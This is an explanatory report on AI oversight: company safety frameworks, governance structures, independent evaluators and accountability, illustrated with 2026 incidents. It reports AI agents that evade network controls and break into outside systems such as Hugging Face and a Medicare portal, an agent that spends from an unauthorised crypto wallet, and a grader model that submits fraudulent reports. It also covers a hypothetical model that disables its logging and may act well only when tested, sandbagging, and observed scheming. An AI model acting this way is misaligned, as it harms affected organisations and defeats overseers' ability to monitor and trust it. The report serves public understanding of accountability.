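# Companies or Independent Groups: Who Should Oversee Advanced AI, and What Happens to Accountability if Safety Groups Lose Influence

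## What does AI oversight consist of, and who can carry it out?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as "frontier" models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions, or work for hours as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little human direction. The company that makes it knows far more about it than anyone else does, including what went into its training, which tests it failed, and what worried the staff. Everyone else depends largely on what the company chooses to publish.

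AI oversight is the attempt to check the companies that develop advanced AI and, where necessary, to make them change course or pay for the damage they cause. The companies do some of this work themselves, and nonprofit testers, watchdogs and campaigners do some from outside. Governments also take part, sometimes under a law and sometimes by asking companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Five tasks

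Any system of control has to do three things: set a standard, gather information and modify behaviour. The legal scholar Julia Black took that idea from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and applied it to regulation (Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*). To control a room's temperature, for example, a household thermostat needs a target temperature, a reading of the room's current temperature, and a way to switch the heating on or off.

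With AI companies, the people who collect the facts are often not the people who decide what the facts mean, and a good deal of outside pressure works only if the public hears about the result. So it is more useful to count five tasks:

1. Setting standards. Someone decides in advance what a model must not do and what a company must check before releasing it. Much of this now sits in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond.
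2. Getting information. Someone tests the model, reads the internal logs and talks to the staff.
3. Judging it. Someone compares the findings with the standard and decides whether they are good enough.
4. Telling the public. Someone publishes enough for users, investors and lawmakers to form a view.
5. Imposing consequences. Someone makes the company fix the problem, delay the release, withdraw the product or pay.

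An organisation can easily have information about a problem without recognising what it means. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

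### Accountability is more than transparency

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

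By contrast, a company that publishes a long safety report on its website is only being transparent. The report may be honest and useful, but it is addressed to nobody, the company decides what to leave out, and no reader has a right to a reply. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. Some scholars would define accountability as reporting and debate, without consequences. Bovens includes consequences because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes accountability from a non-committal supply of information.

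The definition leaves room for outside groups. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman or an audit office, for example, typically exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. A nonprofit without legal powers can therefore contribute to accountability if someone else can act on what it finds. Bovens thought that interest groups and charities often lack the means to judge and sanction on their own.

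He was writing about European public bodies, but others have extended his account to private companies. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts it because it specifies to whom an actor answers, against what standards and with what consequences. In April 2026, Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* used it to grade six existing arrangements from strong to failing, and gave the frontier companies' voluntary commitments the lowest grade. Under these commitments, companies chose what to disclose, no forum could demand a justification, and no body could impose a penalty.

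That grade is one author's judgement, and it seems a little harsh on Bovens's own terms, since bad publicity counts as a consequence and frontier companies do get it. It also predates September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. But the central complaint still holds, because a company that is free to decline to answer has no obligation in the relevant sense unless it has bound itself in a way it cannot easily undo.

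Accountability also comes after the fact, because the actor explains what it has already done. Expecting hard questions later can make people careful now, but some decisions cannot be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over those decisions exists only if somebody can block them beforehand. Oversight of AI has to include the power to block decisions as well as accountability afterwards.

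### The parties and what each holds

Inside a frontier AI company, safety teams test models, build safeguards and advise on release. They see more than any outsider, but they work for the firm whose product they are judging. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on these teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Companies also work together through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes shared practices.

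Independent groups are nonprofits that neither a frontier company nor a government controls. They do four rather different jobs, and one organisation may do several:

- Evaluators test models and safeguards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research are examples. Commercial firms do similar testing; they are outside evaluators too, but not independent groups in this sense.
- Raters compare companies, or whole systems of rules, against a common set of criteria, usually from published documents. Rost's grades are work of this type.
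- Investigators look for what companies have not published, through documents, interviews and records of harm.
- Campaigners try to change what companies or lawmakers do, by mobilising the public, customers or voters.

Of the groups that oversee AI, evaluators work most closely with the models, and their independence is the easiest to compromise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, say that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain this work from year to year. Taking part in a test does not guarantee any of this. In a 2025 exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, while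 Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models. The paper covers African projects and state institutes rather than groups like METR, but the distinction between participation and independence applies reasonably well to them too, because an evaluator may design an excellent test and still need the company's permission to run it.

Within a government, legislatures write law, courts and regulators apply it, and technical institutes test models. Only a government can compel a company, but not every government body has that power. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release but, as Rost notes, cannot compel disclosure, demand changes or block a launch. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in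 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The power to compel comes from legislation and generally applies only within the country that passed it.

The following table is a simplification, since a large campaign group and a two-person watchdog have little in common.

| Party | Information | Expertise | Money | Legal power | Public mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Nearly all of it: models, logs, staff | Deep | Very large | Over their own models and staff, and over access by contract | None |
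| Industry bodies | What members share | Mostly members' own | From members | None over non-members | None |
| Evaluators | What companies let them see, plus public products | Deep, but few people | Grants, and sometimes company fees or credits | None beyond their contracts | None |
| Raters, investigators and campaigners | Published material, leaks, interviews | Varies widely | Mostly grants and donations | None beyond an ordinary citizen's right to sue or petition | Public support, but no vote |
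| Governments | What companies volunteer or the law requires | Uneven, and hard to retain | Taxes | Statutes, courts and penalties, within their borders | Elections, in democracies |

AI companies operate on a far larger scale than the independent groups that examine them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR sent one person for three weeks in March 2026 to examine Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. This was the first assessment of that type at any frontier company, and it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

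No row of the table is complete, as Black would predict, because no single actor has all the knowledge that a complex problem demands or the overview to use every instrument. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies have inside access but little credibility, while outsiders are often credible but lack access. Several of these researchers work for organisations that conduct or promote outside assessments, so they have an interest in the additional auditing they propose, but their description of the problem is hard to dispute.

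Independent groups also get some of their influence from the state. Abbott and Snidal's (2008) study of labour, human rights and environmental standards, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, found that private schemes cannot make binding law or use coercion to enforce their rules. They rely on pressure from consumers and others, on commercial advantage, and on the implicit threat that the state will regulate if firms do not act responsibly. If that threat fades, nonprofits presumably lose some of their influence over firms.

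### One release, from training to launch

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company in California, is training a new model called L5.

Training takes months. Larkfield's managers can pause it at any time, and hardly anyone outside the company knows it is happening. Staff are already using early versions of L5 as agents to write the company's code. Most outside testing would miss this stage, because evaluators usually test a near-release version through an external interface. If Larkfield had made the same promise as Anthropic and OpenAI, an evaluator might be working in its office, reading logs and asking difficult questions. She could raise concerns with management, and perhaps with the board, but she could not halt the training unless Larkfield had signed a contract that let her.

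Then Larkfield's safety team finds that L5, when working as an agent, sometimes switches off the logging that records its actions. Engineers retrain the model, the behaviour disappears from the tests, and the team reports a fix. The safety framework, which Larkfield wrote, permits a launch on that basis.

The company now invites a nonprofit evaluator to test L5 for two weeks. The evaluator sees the logging trick twice. This could mean that the retraining failed, or that it taught the model to behave well only when it detects a test. To find out, she asks for the training records, but Larkfield refuses on grounds of commercial secrecy. She can argue, walk away, or publish if her contract allows it. Real evaluators face similar limits. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the 2026 break-in, and according to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model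 involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Researchers who test models without permission risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, a problem that Adan and colleagues also record.

Persuasion might still work. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed, and Larkfield may well prefer a short delay to an embarrassing report. But a rival is launching next week, and Larkfield's chief executive and board decide whether to wait.

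The law covers part of this decision. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote require companies to bring in outsiders but don't give those outsiders a veto over a launch.

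When Larkfield launches, it reports that it found and corrected a logging problem. Even if this is true, customers cannot tell, because a company that had buried the problem could write the same sentence. Larkfield profits if people believe the report, and it alone holds the records that would settle the matter. An honest company therefore cannot clear itself in a way that a sceptic should accept. It needs an outsider to investigate, with enough access to reach a credible conclusion.

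A month later, users notice gaps in their logs. Investigators collect the cases and publish them. Campaigners write to the banks and hospitals that buy L5, as earlier campaigns over clothing and timber targeted big retailers. Larkfield may give way. If it doesn't, only government can do more. California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents but, as Rost reads it, gives the state no authority over the release. The EU's AI Act lets authorities withdraw systems that break its rules, but 14 of the 27 member states had not named a national authority by the deadline. A court might award damages to a customer who can prove harm. Only a legislature could give a regulator the power to hold back the next model, so asking whether companies or nonprofits should oversee AI leaves out government.

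Much of this would have gone differently if Larkfield had built software that reads heart scans, because the US Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices before they go on sale and can order changes or a recall afterwards. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, and Rost gave it his top grade for accountability. But it still relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with their own devices once they are in use.

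## How do AI companies oversee themselves, and do they keep their promises?

The main argument for leaving most oversight to the companies is that they can see more than outsiders and act faster. Their staff work with a model for months before anyone else does, and they employ most of the people who know how to test one. They can also fix a problem at its source. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July 2026 led its staff to start shutting down the test runs behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and by the next day they had connected the break-in to OpenAI's own agents. The company then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Even a regulator with full legal powers would probably have taken longer, because it would first have had to request the logs.

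Companies can also search on a scale that no outsider can match. When Anthropic learned that its Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which record a model's reasoning and actions. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. By comparison, METR's assessment of Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks. Companies also have legitimate reasons not to share these transcripts, since they can contain confidential material and working attack methods.

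Companies also have plenty to lose. Injured customers can sue, and banks and hospitals can buy from a rival. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, 15 American states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. A defender of company control could add that the right tests for a model change every few months, and a company can rewrite its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

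These arguments are persuasive about companies' information and speed, but less so about their motives. A company would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident, but it keeps the revenue from launching before its rivals. Its reputation suffers only if people find out what happened. The case for company control therefore depends on whether companies write rules that constrain them, follow those rules even when doing so hurts their business, and promptly admit when something goes wrong.

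### How a frontier safety framework works

Companies set out most of these rules in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. The basic rule is that if a model becomes capable of a certain kind of harm, the company must have certain protections in place. Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, might apply such a rule to its model L5 as follows.

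1. Threshold. Larkfield names a danger and decides how much capability would be too much. It might choose biological weapons, and set the line at a model that could guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen.
2. Test. Nobody can measure that directly without doing something appalling, so Larkfield needs a stand-in, which Stelling and colleagues call a key risk indicator. It could be a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, with a score of 60% as the trigger. Staff run the test during training and again before launch.
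3. Safeguard. If L5 scores above 60%, Larkfield has to meet a matching target for its protections, the key control indicator. Its filters might have to block 99 of every 100 attempts by hired testers to extract weapons advice, and its security might have to be good enough to stop a criminal gang stealing the model.
4. Decision. Someone compares the results with the targets and decides whether to launch. If Larkfield cannot meet the safeguard target, a good framework commits it to pause development or release until it can.

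The figures of 60% and 99% are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues want each company to start from a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Larkfield might accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that L5 contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. It would then have to model how such an attack might happen and show that its trigger and filters keep the risk below that level. A company that skips this step still accepts some level of risk, without telling anyone what it is.

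Larkfield has discretion at every step. Its staff choose the questions, how hard to push L5 to show its full ability, and whether to worry about a score as close as 59%. Stelling and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into the thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also warn that a capable model might hide its abilities during a test.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Anthropic missed a similar risk in 2026, when its checks before release did not show how badly its models would behave in the security tests that went wrong. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet.

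### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues marked each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

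Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies declining to promise things that another AI company has already promised. This partly answers the objection that the marks are unfair to a young industry.

Companies fall furthest short of their peers on independent oversight. The best governance practices combined would earn 75%, but the median company got 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check other employees' work and usually report to the board. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, mentioned something similar. Stelling and colleagues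 allow that companies may score poorly on measuring AI risk because the science doesn't exist yet. That explanation is less convincing for internal audit, which banks have had for decades.

In their frameworks, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An outsider who reads that a company will avoid "severe" harm can't tell what it would do in response to a particular test result.

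Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so SaferAI is to some extent grading companies on how closely they follow its own advice. The zeros and the comparisons between companies deserve more weight than the headline percentages. Some of the gaps may also have narrowed since, because the six companies that signed the Accord in September 2026 promised internal checking teams and independent board committees (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

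California's SB 53 now gives some of these documents a little legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. According to the registration statement cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is about $1 million every twelve minutes. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to do whatever the company considers appropriate is hard to violate.

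### Who can overrule the managers

How well a framework works depends on who can enforce it. In most companies, the board of directors has that power, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a further layer of oversight. Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares both companies with Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation.

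Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A hospital that bought a faulty model could sue over its own losses, but it could not ask a court to make the directors give more weight to the public purpose. In practice, the structure allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to require it.

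Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees held a special class of shares that would let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Their power is real but indirect, because they don't review test results or approve launches themselves. A large enough majority of the other shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

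A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees OpenAI's business. Under the restructuring of October 2025, which followed a long campaign by outside groups, the Foundation kept about a quarter of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated several of these terms. They can go to court if the Foundation neglects its mission, and no public official has an obvious equivalent power over Anthropic's trust.

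A board with legal control of a company can still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the investors objected. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The dispute was about more than safety, and OpenAI's structure has changed since then. But a board or trust that wants to stop a launch will face the same pressure from employees and investors, many of whom will be much richer if the launch goes ahead.

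Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She points out that training and running AI takes so much capital that every company depends on investors, whatever its charter says. Anthropic's accounts support her point, showing an operating loss of $1.26 billion in those same nine months.

"Any tensions" is too strong, though. By late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post relaying Axios's reporting. Such a pause is expensive, but OpenAI chose it, so it is little evidence of whether a trustee or a foundation could impose one on managers who disagreed.

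### Promises made and revised

Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made the best-known early promises to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to test their models before release, protect them from theft and publish their limitations, and nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was 52%. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

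That 17% probably makes security look worse than it was. Companies have sensible reasons for not describing their security measures in public, and the researchers could only give credit for what they could see. But everybody else who might want to rely on the promise has the same trouble checking whether companies kept it.

These commitments were meant to lead to firmer requirements, and for a while they did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a narrower promise to publish safety frameworks. That promise is easy to check, and twelve companies had kept it by the time Stelling and colleagues did their scoring.

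Companies have found it harder to keep a framework in place. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Frameworks do need revising, since a test that worked in 2024 may be useless now. But they complain that companies often publish no record of what they changed and why, so outsiders can't tell whether a revision is an improvement.

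Anthropic did explain its biggest change. In the original 2023 version of its scaling policy, the company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not have the required safeguards ready in time. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up no safer. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the protections that very capable models would need. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

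This argument has some merit. With several companies close together at the frontier, a pause by one might delay progress by a few months at most. Anthropic's later assessment of the 2026 incidents is also consistent with the argument, since it calls for a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Yet Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. People valued the promise because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when doing so became hard, but the company was free to remove it at just that point.

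Other companies' rules take competition into account more directly. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and worry that standards could fall together. If every company promises only to be no worse than the others, once one cuts back, the rest can do the same without breaking their promises.

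Promises about staff have also fared badly, at least at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for much more powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left and later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

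The most recent case is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. That would be within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree on much of what happened (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

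Constantin objects that no single team now has a complete view. That may be a loss, especially for dangers that fall between two subjects, although a shared boss could partly make up for it. A company can close a safety team and continue its work, and spreading safety staff through the company can bring them closer to the decisions. But the company then tends to lose a group with its own leader and budget that can object collectively.

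Individual employees can still object. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety problems in good faith, and it offers anonymous reporting channels. These protections are useful, but they mainly help employees raise concerns within the company.

### The 2026 incidents as a test of self-reporting

In 2026 the companies' own AI agents repeatedly got into systems they had no permission to use, or took actions nobody had asked for. These incidents were an unusually good test of self-reporting because the companies held nearly all the evidence, the news was embarrassing, and the people affected often did not know anything had happened.

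| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
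| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | By September | By 10 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false homicide tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the Hugging Face break-in when its staff noticed unauthorised traffic in May. The same team had also seen agents leaving each other messages on an internal software server, but the managers who handled that server's crash on 4 July did not know about the messages. They rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way out. This failure to share information within the company counts against the argument that companies are best placed to oversee their models because they see everything first.

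Outsiders uncovered a separate episode. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They had pieced together deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

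Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described in public. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a security breach. That is a fair point. Under the European Union's code of practice, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The Next Web observes that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki fit neither description neatly. Reports under the code also go to officials, not to the public.

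*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September, twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI released six more cases and introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. The company might have made these changes anyway. But it announced its plan for disclosure rules the day after outsiders showed that it had none, so the outsiders probably deserve some of the credit.

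Outside scrutiny also helped at Anthropic, though indirectly. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. The search had missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for an investigation that METR had not yet started. They included a fourth incident, which was seven months old.

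Anthropic also changed its account of what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was attacking a simulation. After a longer analysis, the company concluded that Claude had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and it said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the first version, the one most people will have read, was more favorable to Claude than the evidence justified.

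By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases on its disclosure page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June and that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent got round the controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. In another, on 26 June, an agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI learned of that payment in September.

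The gap between incident and disclosure seems to have shrunk. The latest of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports, and the case was on the page within ten days. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was watching very closely by then.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how complete the list is. The company had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so that figure doesn't contradict the 19 published cases. But Parekh's newsletter describes OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers working through tens of thousands of episodes. OpenAI chooses which of its own episodes to publish and which to label "critical". Outside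 catalogues can apply a more consistent scale. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by an evaluator, scores 44 cases for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. But these catalogues can include only incidents that somebody has already documented.

### Medicare and the murder tip

The Medicare breach is the best-documented case of slow notice because an Australian senator got the government to release almost 100 pages of its emails and texts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get into one health agency's private data. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public information. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and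 test runs.

Almost a month after that, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to receive security tips from the public. OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and word reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

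The Australian government caused some of this delay. Still, OpenAI took 83 days after the breach to send the email, and its security team knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. Under the EU's five-day rule for serious breaches, it would have had to report by about 17 August. After its software broke into a national health system, OpenAI could presumably also have found a better contact than the public tip line. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman directly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

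Anthropic's false tip did much less damage, but the delay was nearly the same. On 18 July, the company was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as though it might know something about a case. The site marked the entry as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

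Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The spam filter had prevented any harm, but the police did not know the tip existed and would probably never have found out without Anthropic's call.

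OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Anthropic said it was adjusting its training to make such behaviour less likely. It notified each government agency involved in its cases, briefed the White House and gave METR eight weeks of wide access to its records. It also let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. METR and Redwood Research had already published their own report on the Hugging Face break-in.

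Governments drew a different lesson. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the case for the AI safety law that its government wants to introduce in 2027. A few weeks after President Trump told the companies to police themselves, his administration's Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by declaring that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm. In a statement quoted in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), it said this process "is not optional."

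## What do independent groups do, and to whom do they answer?

Independent groups almost never have authority over AI companies. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki had none over OpenAI, and METR had none over Anthropic, although Anthropic's staff came across a fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. Independent groups test models, rate companies, press officials to use existing law and help write new law, all of which require others to cooperate. It is also hard to tell how much a group has achieved, because companies seldom explain why they change course and groups that campaigned for a change have an incentive to claim credit for it.

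### Testing

An evaluator can discover things about a model that its developer missed or would rather not publish, but how much it finds depends on its access. Most outside assessments still use public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When companies offer more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts that the public can't read, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes.

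METR's work on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model is a well-documented case of an evaluator changing what a company did. OpenAI planned to release the model's weights in 2025, which would let anyone download and modify it, and the release could not be undone. OpenAI therefore first tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by retraining it, as an attacker might, and checked whether the result crossed the "High" danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered urgent.

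One urgent request, from METR, was for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's danger rating might well depend on this one. OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated the scores and retested all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to the retraining data, which better prepared its imaginary attacker for the test.

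METR improved the tests, but nothing suggests that it changed the decision to release. OpenAI had accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. When METR asked for the exact thresholds, OpenAI said it had them but did not share them. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication, and used that right to remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. OpenAI's own published description of the model did list the recommendations the company had turned down.

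Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, came closer to influencing a release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report it published with the model in May 2025, describes Apollo's tests of an early version. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in the early version, so Apollo's tests probably did more to confirm the problem than to reveal it.

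Evaluators can sometimes find problems with less access. Transluce, an American nonprofit, talked to a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found that its answers described running code on a laptop it did not have. Transluce published the finding around the time of the launch, which was useful to customers but too late to affect the release.

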